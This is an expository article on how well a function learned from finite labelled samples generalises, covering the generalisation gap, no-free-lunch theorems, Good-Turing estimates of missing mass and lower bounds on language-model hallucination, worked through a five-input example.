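# Evaluating a learned function from finite labelled samples: unseen inputs, conflicting labels and the generalisation gap

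## What a finite sample tells us about a function

Supervised learning constructs a function from examples. People collect inputs, such as photographs, emails or patient measurements, and label each one with the output the function should give. A learning algorithm then searches for a function that reproduces those outputs. Spam filters and programs that read handwritten digits are built this way. Their users mainly want correct outputs for new inputs, since the answers for the collected examples are already known.

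People can check the function only on inputs whose answers they have, and these are always few compared with the inputs that might turn up. The textbook chapter *Generalization* notes that the largest public collections of labelled photographs hold millions of images, a vanishingly small share of all possible images at a megapixel resolution. So the usual practice is to average the function's errors over a finite list of labelled examples and treat the average as an estimate of its performance on other inputs. The estimate can be poor because the list leaves out part of the domain, because it gives the same input different labels, or for other, unrelated reasons.

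### The set-up and a five-input example

An input is whatever the function receives, a label is the output attached to it, and the domain is the set of all possible inputs. In the standard framework, which von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008) present in *Statistical Learning Theory*, a probability distribution over input-label pairs determines how often each input occurs and how likely each label is for that input. Each pair is called an example, and a sample is a list of examples drawn independently from this distribution. Sutherland (2025) points out in *CPSC 532D — Statistical Learning Theory* that the common name "training set" is slightly wrong, because the same pair may occur more than once and the repeats count.

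A domain of five inputs with labels 0 and 1 is enough to show most of what can go wrong. Suppose eight draws produced the labels in the last column.

| Input | Probability | Chance of label 1 | Labels in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.4 | 0.75 | 1, 1, 1, 0 |
| b | 0.2 | 1 | 1, 1 |
| c | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| d | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| e | 0.1 | 0 | none |

A learner has only the sample. The two middle columns describe the distribution, which nobody knows in a real problem. We include them to compare a function's true performance with its measured performance.

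The assumption that samples are drawn independently from one distribution is strong. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf think it is safe for handwritten digits from many writers but badly wrong for drug discovery, where laboratory tests are expensive and chemists label only a few hand-picked compounds. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) acknowledges in a footnote that real samples typically fail to be independent. Rosasco notes in his lecture slides that theorists can relax independence without changing the framework much, but that giving up the single distribution requires a substantially different framework. It can also be hard to say what the distribution is. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, invite the reader to try taking a random sample of spoken English sentences.

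### Loss functions

A loss function assigns a number to one prediction, given the observed label. The 0-1 loss is 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one, so its average is the error rate. Squared loss is the squared difference between the prediction and the label, though some writers multiply this by one half. It suits labels that are quantities, such as the hectares that forest fires burn in a region in a year.

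Logarithmic loss applies to functions that output probabilities. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the function gave to the label that occurred. A prediction of 0.5 has a loss of about 0.69 whichever label occurs. A prediction of 0.99 has a loss of 0.01 if the favoured label occurs and 4.6 if it does not, and certainty in the wrong label has infinite loss. Sutherland's logistic loss is the same quantity, written for a raw score instead of a probability.

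Practitioners often train a function with one loss and evaluate it with another. Finding the function with the fewest errors on a sample is computationally intractable in the worst case, even among linear rules. Hardt and Recht explain that practitioners therefore minimise a smoother substitute, such as logistic loss, and hope that this also lowers the error rate. Below, "loss" means 0-1 loss unless stated otherwise.

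### Empirical risk, population risk and the gap between them

The empirical risk of a function f is its average loss on the n examples in a sample:

R̂(f) = (1/n) × the sum of loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) over the n examples.

The population risk is its expected loss on a new example from the distribution that produced the sample:

R(f) = the expected value of loss(f(X), Y).

Anyone with the sample can compute the empirical risk R̂(f), but computing the population risk R(f) requires the distribution. The difference R(f) − R̂(f) is the generalisation gap, and a positive gap means that the empirical risk underestimates the population risk. *Generalization* subtracts in the opposite order, and von Luxburg and Schölkopf use the absolute value, which doesn't show whether the empirical risk is too low or too high.

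Population risk is by definition empirical risk plus the generalisation gap. Hardt and Recht call this a useful tautology because it separates two tasks. Optimisation can make the empirical risk small, but something else has to keep the gap small. Neither is enough alone. For example, a function that outputs 0 for every input has almost no gap on a large sample but is almost always useless.

### A partial function, or only a relation

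A labelled sample is a partial function if no input in it has two different labels. It specifies one output for each input it contains and none for the rest of the domain. For inputs that are strings of bits, *On Learning with LAD* (Jothishwaran, Srivastava and colleagues, 2023) describes this partial function as two disjoint sets, the "true" points and the "false" points. An extension is a function that agrees with both sets and has an output for every input in the domain. If the labels are binary and the sample omits k inputs, there are 2 to the power k extensions, all with zero empirical risk.

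In the sample of eight, a is paired with both 1 and 0, so the sample is a relation, a collection of pairs in which one input may have several outputs, but not a partial function. A function must give a single output on a, so it gets at least one of the four draws of a wrong.

Harel, Hoza and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets*, call a dataset consistent when equal inputs always have equal labels. Only a consistent dataset allows a perfect fit, and their learning procedure returns an arbitrary function when the dataset is inconsistent. This is a reasonable shortcut in their setting because the number of draws stays well below 1/√p, where p is the probability of the most common input. Repeated inputs are then unlikely, just as shared birthdays are unlikely in a very small group. In the five-input domain, that threshold would be about 1.6 draws.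 A sample of eight is far above it, and roughly 53% of such samples would contain both labels for the input a.

When data may contain errors, it is natural to look for the closest fit instead of exact agreement. *Monotone Extensions of Boolean Data Sets* (Boros et al., 1997) treats "best-fit" extensions separately from "error-free" ones. For 0-1 loss, the best fit on a repeated input is its majority label. Replacing the four labels of a with their majority, 1, turns the relation back into a partial function on a, b, c and d, which has exactly two extensions that differ only on e.

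### The example worked through

Both extensions predict 1 on a, b and d, and 0 on c. Each makes one error in eight draws, on the draw of a with label 0, so its empirical risk is 1/8 = 0.125. No function can have a lower empirical risk on this sample, because a appears with both labels. The prediction on e does not affect this figure, since e contributes no term to the sum.

The prediction on e does affect the population risk. Input a has probability 0.4 and has label 0 a quarter of the time, so predicting 1 there adds 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10 to the risk. Predictions on b, c and d are always right. Input e has probability 0.1 and its label is always 0, so predicting 1 adds a further 0.1 × 1 = 0.10 and predicting 0 adds nothing.

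| | Predict 1 on e | Predict 0 on e |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical risk | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Population risk from seen inputs | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Population risk from unseen inputs | 0.10 | 0 |
| Population risk | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Generalisation gap | +0.075 | −0.025 |

One function is wrong twice as often as the other, and the measured loss is the same for both.

The split in the middle rows works for any function and any sample. The risk is the sum, over all inputs, of each input's probability times the function's expected loss there, and the seen and unseen inputs can be summed separately. *Generalization to Unseen Cases*, by Roos, Grünwald and colleagues, names the parts. The missing mass is the total probability of the inputs absent from the sample, here 0.1. The off-training-set error is the error rate on new inputs that are absent from the sample, here 1 or 0 depending on the prediction on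 e. The product of these two is the unseen part of the risk. The seen part is the sample coverage, 0.9, times the error rate on the seen inputs, about 0.11.

The gap is negative because input a, by chance, makes up half of the sample but has a probability of only 0.4. Since a is the only seen input on which the function ever errs, the sample overstates the seen part of the risk by 0.25 × (0.5 − 0.4) = 0.025. For the function that predicts 1 on e, this overstatement partly offsets the missing error on e, so its gap is 0.075 rather than 0.10. Because two distortions can offset each other, a small gap is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

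With 0-1 loss, unseen inputs can add at most the missing mass to the risk, but with logarithmic loss there is no limit to what they can add. For example, a function that gives label 1 a probability of 0.75 on a, and is certain and correct on b, c and d, has an empirical risk of about 0.28. The seen inputs contribute about 0.22 to its population risk. The unseen input e adds 0.07 if the function gives label 1 a probability of 0.5 there, 0.46 if it gives 0.99, and an infinite amount if it gives 1. The empirical risk is the same in all three cases.

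### Separate causes of a misleading loss

Chance in sampling affects a function's measured error even when the function was chosen before any data existed. For example, the function that predicts 0 on e has a population risk of 0.10. On fresh samples of eight, it makes no errors in about 43% of samples, one error in 38%, and two or more in 19%. No sample of eight can have an error rate of exactly 0.10, but the expected error rate across samples is exactly 0.10. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) calls the empirical risk of a fixed function an unbiased estimator of its population risk. The empirical risk varies less between samples when the samples are larger.

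Choosing the function on the same data removes that protection. Columbia University's *Generalization theory* (2023), a set of lecture slides, distinguishes a classifier chosen "before even looking at the training data" from one chosen because of those data. Suppose a sample contains the input *a* exactly once. A rule that copies the majority label copies that one label, so its measured error on *a* is zero whichever label it was. The rule will be wrong on a quarter of later cases of *a* if the label was 1, which happens three times in four, and on three quarters of them if it was 0. Its true error rate on *a* averages 0.375.

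An experiment by Jothishwaran and colleagues shows the same effect on a larger scale. They generated 100 random functions on ten-bit inputs, drew 50 samples from each, and kept the rules that best fitted each sample from a class of 960. Each rule outputs 1 exactly when three chosen bits have specified values. Because the target functions were random, the true error rate averages about 0.5 whichever rule is chosen. The average measured error of the best-fitting rules was 0.007 on samples of two, 0.185 on samples of ten and 0.375 on samples of sixty. Even with sixty examples, the measured error was therefore about 0.125 below the true error on average. Some theorems limit this effect, and the limits depend on how rich the class of candidate functions is.

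Unseen inputs overlap with both of these causes but should be treated separately. If a function is fixed in advance, the absence of e from one sample is due to chance, and other samples compensate for it. But a fitted function's output on e comes from the algorithm's default behaviour, since the algorithm had no label for e. *Generalization* compares two students preparing for an exam, one who memorises the answers to old papers and one who learns patterns and gets 90% right. The memoriser does better on recycled questions, with 100%, but that score doesn't show how she will do on new ones.

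Conflicting labels have several causes, which affect the measured loss differently. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf note that people make mistakes when they label emails as spam, and that classes can overlap. If the task is to predict gender from height alone, for example, a person 1.80 metres tall may be male or female. In both cases, any function of the given input will make some errors.

*PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) studies a further case, in which the differing labels are all correct. A theorem has many valid proofs and a specification has many valid programs, but the training data usually show only one. Scoring predictions against that one answer counts other valid answers as errors. If both labels on a were correct, the function that predicts 0 on e would have a true risk of zero, and its measured risk of 0.125 would come entirely from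 the scoring.

A change of distribution changes the population risk itself. Suppose the share of e rises from 0.1 to 0.5 and the shares of the other inputs shrink in proportion. The function that predicts 1 on e then errs on about 56% of new cases instead of 20%, and the one that predicts 0 on e errs on about 6% instead of 10%. Measuring either function on more examples from the old distribution would only estimate its old risk more precisely.

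## Why the observed labels alone cannot settle the unseen ones

In the five-input example, the eight observed labels are equally consistent with either label for e, but a learning algorithm still has to predict one. The no-free-lunch theorems generalise this to every learning algorithm and every sample that leaves part of the domain unseen. Every algorithm does exactly as well on the unseen inputs as random guessing when its performance is averaged over all possible labels for those inputs.

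The usual reference is Wolpert (1996), *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, trace an earlier version to 1992 and mention a closely related result that Schaffer presented in 1994 as a "conservation law for generalization performance". Wolpert (2020) describes the first theorems as formalising worries that go back to David Hume, the eighteenth-century philosopher who asked what justifies conclusions about unobserved cases.

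### A proof by counting

Take a domain of ten inputs, each with one correct label, 0 or 1. A learner (any rule that turns a sample into a function) receives six of the inputs with their labels and outputs a function f on all ten. As a formula, the off-training-set error of f is a conditional probability:

off-training-set error = Pr( f(X) ≠ Y, given that X is not in the sample ).

Four labels are missing, so there are 2⁴ = 16 ways to complete the list. The learner has seen only the six labels, which are the same in all 16 completions, so it makes the same four predictions in each. If the four unseen inputs are equally likely, the errors are as follows.

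| Wrong predictions out of four | Completions | Off-training-set error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |

The average error over the 16 completions is 1/2, and the table is the same whichever four predictions the learner makes. The average is still 1/2 when the inputs are not equally likely. On any single unseen input, eight completions have label 1 and eight have label 0, so either prediction is wrong in half of them. The off-training-set error is a weighted average of the errors on single inputs, so it also averages 1/2.

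The proof does not depend on how the learner used the six labels. A learner's average error on the unseen inputs is 1/2 whether it picks the function with the fewest errors on the sample or the one with the most. The result also holds over all 1,024 functions on the domain, since each of the 64 possible labellings of the six seen inputs has 16 completions. Sterkenburg and Grünwald give a version for noisy labels, in which each input has its own chance p of label 1 and every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Predicting 1 is then wrong with probability 1 − p, which again averages 1/2.

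The choice of loss matters. Under logarithmic loss, a prediction of 0.99 has an average loss of 2.3 over the two possible labels, against 0.69 for a prediction of 0.5. A learner that always predicts 0.5 therefore beats a confident one even under uniform averaging, but its advantage has nothing to do with the data.

Wolpert concludes that for any two algorithms there are, loosely speaking, "as many" targets on which the first has the lower expected off-training-set error as targets on which the second does. One of his examples is cross-validation, which chooses between algorithms by testing them on parts of the sample held back from training. By this count, it does no better than "anti-cross-validation", which chooses the algorithm that does worst on those tests.

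### A hard distribution for every learner

Textbooks usually give a theorem about a single bad case. The standard source is *Understanding Machine Learning* by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, and *Chapter 5*, from a set of online lecture notes, states the theorem compactly. For any binary classification learner and any sample size m smaller than half the number of inputs in the domain, there is a distribution for which some function has zero population risk, but the function learned from m examples has a population risk of at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

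The proof reuses the counting argument with 2m equally likely inputs, labelled by a function drawn at random from all the functions on them. A sample of m draws contains at most m different inputs, so at least half of the 2m inputs remain unseen. The learner errs on half of the unseen inputs on average, so its population risk averages at least 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Since this average is over all the functions, at least one of them must give an expected risk of 1/4 or more, and that function supplies the hard distribution. *Formal Learning Theory Kernel* states the theorem in this form.

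The fractions 1/7 and 1/8 follow from the expected risk being at least 1/4. Let q be the probability that the risk is at least 1/8. The risk is at most 1 in those cases and below 1/8 in the others, so the expected risk is at most q + (1 − q)/8. This can reach 1/4 only if q is at least 1/7. *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning* (Hirata, 2025) is a machine-checked formalisation of the textbook theorem.

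These constants understate the problem when the sample is small relative to the domain. With ten equally likely inputs and five draws, the sample misses 59% of the domain on average, so the risk averages at least 0.295 over all target functions. When the domain is much larger than the sample, the sample misses nearly all of it. The web notes *No free lunch theorems* give a version for this case, in which the expected risk can be arbitrarily close to 1/2 even though a perfect function exists. If the domain is infinite and the target can be any function, no sample size guarantees a low risk.

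The hard distribution is chosen after the learner and tailored to it. Another learner can do perfectly on the same distribution, for instance one that always outputs the correct function whatever the data. The theorem therefore rules out a learner that succeeds on every problem, but it doesn't show that any particular problem is hard for all learners.

### What uniform averaging assumes

Giving all 1,024 functions equal weight is the same as tossing a fair coin for each input's label. The labels are then independent, so the seen ones carry no information about the unseen ones. Even if all six seen inputs have label 1, a seventh has label 1 in only half of the completions. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite a 1995 analysis by Rao and colleagues, who called this "a uniformly random universe, in which learning is impossible". On this reading, learning fails in the original theorem because the assumption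 of equal weights already rules it out.

There is another way to be "uniform". Suppose that every possible number of 1s among the ten labels, from 0 to 10, is equally likely, and that all arrangements with the same number of 1s are equally likely too. After six 1s in six seen inputs, the chance that any given unseen input has label 1 is 7/8. A learner that repeats the label it has seen has an average off-training-set error of 1/8, and one that predicts the opposite label has an error of 7/8. The seen labels are therefore very informative under this distribution and worthless under the earlier one, although both look like neutral expressions of ignorance. Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that philosophers and statisticians long ago gave up the idea that a uniform distribution is an objective default.

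Wolpert asked what one can prove without assumptions about the target. He did not claim that the world is uniform, or that all algorithms do equally well in practice. He granted that a non-uniform distribution over targets would favour some algorithms, but pointed out that it could just as well favour the wrong ones. He therefore held that people who use an algorithm must show that the real distribution suits it before they can claim a formal justification. He also averaged over the possible distributions, found that the algorithms again did equally well on average, and concluded that the uniform distribution is the average case, not a pathological one.

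Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that the second average also needs weights, so the original objection applies to it too. They place the burden on Wolpert to justify the uniform weights. They also doubt that it makes sense to assign objective probabilities to learning problems at all.

That seems right as a reply to the claim that all algorithms are equivalent. It does not affect the textbook theorem, which uses the uniform average only to prove that a hard distribution exists. One claim can hold without the other. Sterkenburg and Grünwald describe results by Belot on predicting endless sequences of 0s and 1s, where for every algorithm there is another that succeeds in all the same cases and more, so some algorithms are strictly better than others but none is best.

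### Inductive bias

To do better than guessing, a learner needs an assumption, usually called an inductive bias, that links the labels of different inputs. It may be a restriction to certain functions or a preference among functions that fit the sample equally well. Restricting the learner to a hypothesis class reflects a belief that some function in the class has a low error on the task (Stefanus, 2018, *Foundations for Machine Learning*).

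For example, number the ten inputs from 1 to 10 and suppose that the correct label is 0 up to some point and 1 beyond it. The observed labels are 0 for inputs 1, 2 and 4, and 1 for inputs 7, 9 and 10. Input 3 must then have label 0 and input 8 must have label 1. Only inputs 5 and 6 are undetermined, which leaves three of the 16 completions. Predicting 0 on inputs 3 and 5 and 1 on inputs 6 and 8 gives an average off-training-set error of 1/6 over those three, and reversing all four predictions gives 5/6.

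The six labels are the same in every completion, so the improvement comes entirely from the assumption. The other 13 completions also fit the observed labels perfectly, so the sample contains no evidence against them. If one of them is correct, the learner will make at least one error on the four unseen inputs, and its empirical risk will still be zero.

### Whether off-training-set error is the right measure

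Most of learning theory deals with population risk, which also counts new examples whose inputs are already in the sample. Critics of the theorems have argued that population risk is what people normally mean by generalisation, and that Wolpert's measure leaves out cases in which the learner has plainly learned something. In the five-input example, the function that predicts 1 on e has an off-training-set error of 1, but its population risk is only 0.20, of which 0.10 comes from e and 0.10 from the varying labels of a. When labels are noisy, a learner can also learn more about inputs it has already seen, such as which label is more common on a, and off-training-set error does not measure this.

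The objection matters in small domains but very little in large ones. With 40 yes-or-no features, there are about 1.1 trillion possible inputs. If these are equally likely and the sample has fewer than a million examples, Sterkenburg and Grünwald calculate that the two measures differ by less than about one millionth on average. Switching to population risk does not avoid the theorem in such a large domain, because almost every new input is unseen.

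Roos and colleagues defend the measure as relevant and intuitive, because "generalisation" ordinarily refers to unseen cases. They think the theorems are valid but some of the conclusions people draw from them are too pessimistic. They show that when a sample contains few repeated inputs, any guarantee about population risk carries over to unseen inputs in a modestly weaker form, and that one can estimate from the sample how much weaker it is.

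Sterkenburg and Grünwald reconcile such guarantees with the fact that every learner averages 1/2 by noting that the guarantees only compare a learner with the functions in its class. Suppose a learner chooses from a class of 1,000 functions using 100,000 examples. Its expected population risk is within about 0.006 of the best function in the class if it minimises empirical risk, and within about 0.006 of the worst if it maximises empirical risk. Under uniform averaging in a very large domain, both learners must also have a risk of about 1/2. Both statements can be true only if the best and worst functions in the class are themselves close to 1/2, which leaves no good function for the learner to find.

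Wolpert also claims that one cannot infer a probably small off-training-set error from a low empirical risk, a large sample and a small VC dimension, which is a measure of how rich the class is. This sounds like a denial of learning theory, but the two take different things as given. Learning theory considers a function fixed in advance and guarantees that it will rarely match the labels by coincidence. With 20 different inputs and coin-toss labels, such a match happens about once in a million attempts. Wolpert's claim concerns the case where a match has already occurred. If the labels are coin tosses, the matching function still errs on half of the unseen inputs on average. Someone who sees a perfect match cannot tell from the guarantee alone whether it is a coincidence, because that depends on how plausible good functions were to begin with.

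### Justifying a learner relative to a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that the theorems apply to "data-only" learners, which receive only a sample, and that many standard methods work differently. Empirical risk minimisation, for example, takes both a sample and a hypothesis class. The user chooses the class, which provides the inductive bias, so it is reasonable to ask only that the method do about as well as the class allows.

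By that standard, minimising empirical risk is clearly better than maximising it. If the class is small enough for the sample, minimising leads towards the best function in the class and maximising leads towards the worst. The two authors call it "an aberration" to say that the two procedures are equally justified. They know of no comparable condition under which maximising is provably better with the same class.

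This answers the comparison with anti-learning well, but the choice of class still needs a defence. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) says explicitly that a method can be justified relative to a model, but that no model has an absolute justification. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that defending one assumption leads to earlier assumptions, and eventually to Hume's problem. They borrow from philosophers such as Sober and Okasha the idea that each inference needs some assumption of its own, a much weaker claim than that all inferences need the same one. A chemist, for example, can defend an assumption about certain compounds without first showing that nature is uniform.

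Their account fits neural networks less well, as they admit. A large network can represent practically any continuous function, so the class by itself imposes almost no bias. Much of the bias comes from the training procedure, which tends to reach particular solutions among the many that fit the sample. The user therefore has not chosen an explicit assumption that anyone could defend or attack.

### Compressible data

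A third reply is to look for a regularity that many real problems share. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues do this in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (2023), using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output in a fixed programming language. Almost all long strings of random labels are incompressible. Fewer than two in a million have a program at least 20 bits shorter than the string itself.

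A classifier that predicts well can be used to compress labels. If it gives a probability of 0.9 to the correct label on each of 1,000 examples, someone who has the inputs and the classifier can encode the labels in about 154 bits, compared with 1,000 bits for writing them out. Including the classifier's description still saves space if that description takes less than about 800 bits. Random labels can't be compressed this way, so no classifier with a description much shorter than the label list can predict them well. Goldblum and colleagues use this argument to prove their own no-free-lunch theorem.

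They then trained networks on real datasets and measured the compressed size of the labels, including the size of the network. For two standard image collections and most of the tables they tried, the compressed size was well below that of the raw labels. On the image collections, this let them reject with extremely high confidence the hypothesis that the labels were uniformly random. They also arranged tabular data, such as records of airline delays, as images and trained networks designed for vision on them. The networks still generalised, which suggests that their bias towards simple functions is useful well outside vision.

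Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, observes that the field has moved from hand-made features to one architecture, the transformer, for nearly everything, although people often cite the no-free-lunch theorems as a reason to build a specialised learner for each problem. Wilson recommends a very flexible class of functions with a "soft" bias, a preference for simple functions that rules nothing out. In the ten-input example, this would mean preferring a single switch from 0 to 1 while allowing more switches if they are needed to fit the labels.

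The experiments are good evidence against uniform averaging as a description of the problems people work on, but weaker evidence about the next problem. People tend to collect and label data where they already expect a pattern, and generalising from past datasets to future ones is itself an induction. Simplicity also depends on the programming language, and the choice of language can decide which completion of a list as short as ten labels counts as simplest.

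Wilson, however, uses a bound showing that, with high probability, population risk exceeds empirical risk by at most an amount that grows with the function's compressed size and shrinks with the sample size. The bound assumes independent examples and a coding scheme chosen in advance, but it does not require the target to be simple or assume anything else about it. It is informative when a short function fits a large sample well. If the labels are coin tosses, short functions will almost certainly fit a large sample badly and functions that fit it well will be long, so the bound guarantees nothing better than guessing.

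## Measuring how much of the domain is unseen

The missing mass limits how much unseen inputs can add to the error rate. It can be estimated from the inputs in the sample, without their labels or the learned function, but the sample cannot show which predictions on unseen inputs are right.

### The Good-Turing estimate

The sample contains no unseen inputs, so simply counting them always gives zero. A better method is to leave out one draw at a time and check whether its input still occurs among the other n − 1. If it doesn't, the draw would have been new to someone who had seen only the others. This happens exactly when the input occurs once in the whole sample, which suggests the following estimate:

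Good-Turing estimate = (number of inputs that occur exactly once) / n.

The statistician I. J. Good published the Good–Turing estimator in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. Ecologists use it to judge how much of a habitat's wildlife a survey has missed, and linguists use it to do the same for words in a sample of text.

To see how accurate it is on average, take an input with probability p. All n draws miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and it then adds p to the missing mass. It occurs exactly once with probability np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, and it then adds 1/n to the estimate. Summing over all inputs gives the two expectations:

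expected missing mass = Σ p(1 − p)ⁿ

expected estimate = Σ p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

Each term in the second sum lacks one factor of 1 − p, so the estimate is slightly too high on average. The difference is

bias = Σ p²(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = (1/n) × Σ p × np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹.

The last sum multiplies each input's probability by its chance of occurring exactly once, so it equals the expected total probability of the inputs that occur exactly once. This cannot exceed 1, so the bias is at most 1/n for any distribution and any domain size.

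In the running example, c and d occur once each, so the estimate is 2/8 = 0.25. Only e is missing, so the true missing mass is 0.10 and the estimate is 0.15 too high. Bias accounts for about 0.03 of this error, because over all possible samples of eight from this distribution the estimate averages 0.19 and the missing mass averages 0.16. The other 0.12 is chance. This sample has more inputs that occur once than average, which adds 0.06, and it misses less of the domain than average, which adds another 0.06. If one of the four draws of a had been a second c, the estimate would have been 0.125 and the missing mass would still have been 0.10.

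An error of 0.15 is unremarkable for such a small sample, since the root-mean-square error in this example is 0.22. In *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation*, Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh (2017) showed that for large n the estimator's worst-case mean squared error is between 0.608/n and 0.618/n. With 10,000 examples, the typical error is therefore at most about 0.008. They also proved that no other estimator can have a worst-case mean squared error below about 0.25/n, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.005 for the same sample, so a better method could reduce the worst-case error only by a limited amount.

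An appendix to Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, derives a guarantee for a single sample from earlier results by McAllester, Schapire and Ortiz. With probability at least 1 − γ, the estimate differs from the missing mass by at most

1/n + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ)/n).

At 95% confidence, this margin is about 0.05 for 10,000 examples, but for eight examples it is above 1 and therefore useless. The guarantee requires the examples to be drawn independently from one distribution, and it covers only new inputs from that distribution.

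### From repeated inputs to the error on unseen ones

In many machine-learning datasets the missing mass is close to 1, so it sets no useful limit on the harm from unseen inputs. But population risk and off-training-set error are then nearly equal, as in the earlier example with 40 yes-or-no features.

The split of the risk into seen and unseen parts shows why. Write C for the sample coverage, R for the population risk, and S and U for the error rates on seen and unseen inputs. Then R = C × S + (1 − C) × U, which rearranges to

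U − R = C × (U − S).

Error rates lie between 0 and 1, so the off-training-set error U and the population risk R differ by at most the coverage. In the running example the coverage is 0.9, so the difference of 0.80 for the function that predicts 1 on e is within this bound.

Roos and colleagues prove this inequality and then bound the coverage by counting repeats, which are draws whose input occurred earlier in the sample. A sample of n draws contains at most n different inputs, so its coverage cannot exceed the total probability of the n most probable inputs. If that total were large, many draws would come from just those n inputs, and some would be repeats. A sample with few repeats is evidence that the total, and therefore the coverage, is small.

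The Abalone dataset, which holds measurements of shellfish, has 4,177 examples and no repeats. About 160 draws from the 4,177 most probable inputs would include at least one repeat about 95% of the time if those inputs were equally likely, and more often otherwise. So fewer than about 160 of the examples probably came from these inputs, and with roughly 95% confidence their total probability is no more than 160/4,177, or 0.038. Roos and colleagues get the same figure from their exact formula.

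The table gives their bounds for some of the datasets they examined. The last column bounds the same quantity using the Good-Turing margin above. Each repeat reduces the number of inputs that occur once by at most two, so r repeats leave at least n − 2r of them, and the estimated coverage is at most 2r/n. Adding the margin to 2r/n gives the bound.

| Dataset | Examples | Repeats | Roos and colleagues, 95% | From the Good-Turing margin, 95% |
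|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone | 4,177 | 0 | 0.038 | 0.079 |
| Credit Approval | 690 | 0 | 0.096 | 0.194 |
| Adult | 32,562 | 25 | 0.096 | 0.030 |
| Page Blocks | 5,473 | 80 | 0.351 | 0.098 |
| Letter Recognition | 20,000 | 1,332 | 0.650 | 0.169 |
| Breast Cancer (Original) | 699 | 236 | 1.0 | 0.87 |

These bounds depend only on the inputs, so they hold for every function at once, however the learner chose it. Suppose a classifier for the Adult census records has a population risk of at most 0.15. With a coverage of at most 0.096, its error rate on unseen records is at most 0.246. A second inequality in the same lemma, U ≤ R/(1 − C), tightens this bound to 0.166.

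The bound by Roos and colleagues becomes useless when repeats are common, largely because of how it is proved. To allow for r repeats, the proof adds up probabilities over every way of discarding r draws so that the rest are all different. With 1,332 repeats, the number of ways is enormous and the sum greatly overstates the true probability, so the bound can rule out only distributions with very high coverage. A larger sample does not help in the long run, because under a fixed distribution repeats either never occur or eventually make up at least some fixed share of the sample.

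Roos and colleagues recommended Good-Turing bounds for language data, where samples are large and repeats are frequent. They also suggested that someone might prove a bound that grows only with r/n and 1/√n. The last column uses a bound of this form, which is much tighter for Letter Recognition and looser for the datasets with no repeats. No proof technique could give a tight bound for the Breast Cancer data, because about a third of that sample consists of repeats. Its coverage may really be high, and its error rates on seen and unseen inputs may be far apart.

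### Facts that follow no pattern

For most tasks, a model can predict well even when the missing mass is high, because seen inputs carry information about unseen ones. Birthdays are an exception, because knowing a thousand people's birthdays doesn't help predict the next person's. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, with an instruction to answer only if the date was known. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. People call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations.

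In their "arbitrary facts" model, each prompt, such as a request for a named person's birthday, has one correct answer, chosen uniformly at random and independently of all other answers. The training data consist of N prompts, each paired with either the correct answer or "I don't know", so the data contain no errors. A learning algorithm uses them to produce a language model, a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. The error rate, err, is the probability that the model gives a wrong answer to a new prompt drawn in the same way as the training prompts.

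Their Theorem 2 states that for any learning algorithm, with probability at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

The table defines each term and works out the bound for birthdays, assuming a singleton rate of 0.20 and perfect calibration.

| Term | Meaning | N = 10⁶ | N = 10⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|
| sr | Singleton rate: the number of prompts that the training data answer exactly once, divided by N | 0.200 | 0.200 |
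| 2/E | E is the smallest number of wrong answers to any prompt, here 364. The 2 counts the valid responses: the right date and "I don't know" | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| (35 + 6 ln N)/√N | Allowance for chance in the training sample | 0.118 | 0.015 |
| δ | Miscalibration | 0 | 0 |
| Lower bound on err | | 0.08 | 0.18 |

With 100,000 examples, the allowance for chance would be 0.33, so the theorem would guarantee nothing. As N grows, the bound approaches the singleton rate. Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated algorithm whose error rate is at most about 0.21 for a million examples and 0.20 for a hundred million, so the lower bound is nearly exact for large samples.

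The bound counts errors about people whose birthdays are absent from the training data. The singleton rate matters because it is a Good-Turing estimate, adjusted for "I don't know" responses, of how often such people will come up. The bound holds even if the model memorises the birthdays that appear only once in the training data.

The proof has three steps. The first shows that the singleton rate is close to the missing mass. The second considers an easier task, in which a program labels statements as valid or invalid, and half of the statements are true while the other half are random errors. For an unseen person, training cannot depend on the correct date, so the date can be treated as if it were drawn at random after training. Whatever labels the program gives to the 365 dates, its average error rate on that person is then 1/2, much as in the no-free-lunch theorems. The third step turns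 a language model into such a program by counting a response as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/E. The model's error rate must be at least about twice the program's, minus corrections for E and for miscalibration. Since unseen people contribute half the missing mass to the program's error rate, the model's error rate is at least about the missing mass, minus those corrections.

The theorem extends one in Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, which covered text generated without a prompt and had no "I don't know" response. Their singleton rate is called the monofact rate, the share of training examples stating a fact that occurs exactly once. With 99% probability, the hallucination rate is at least

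monofact rate − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible hallucinations) − 7/√n.

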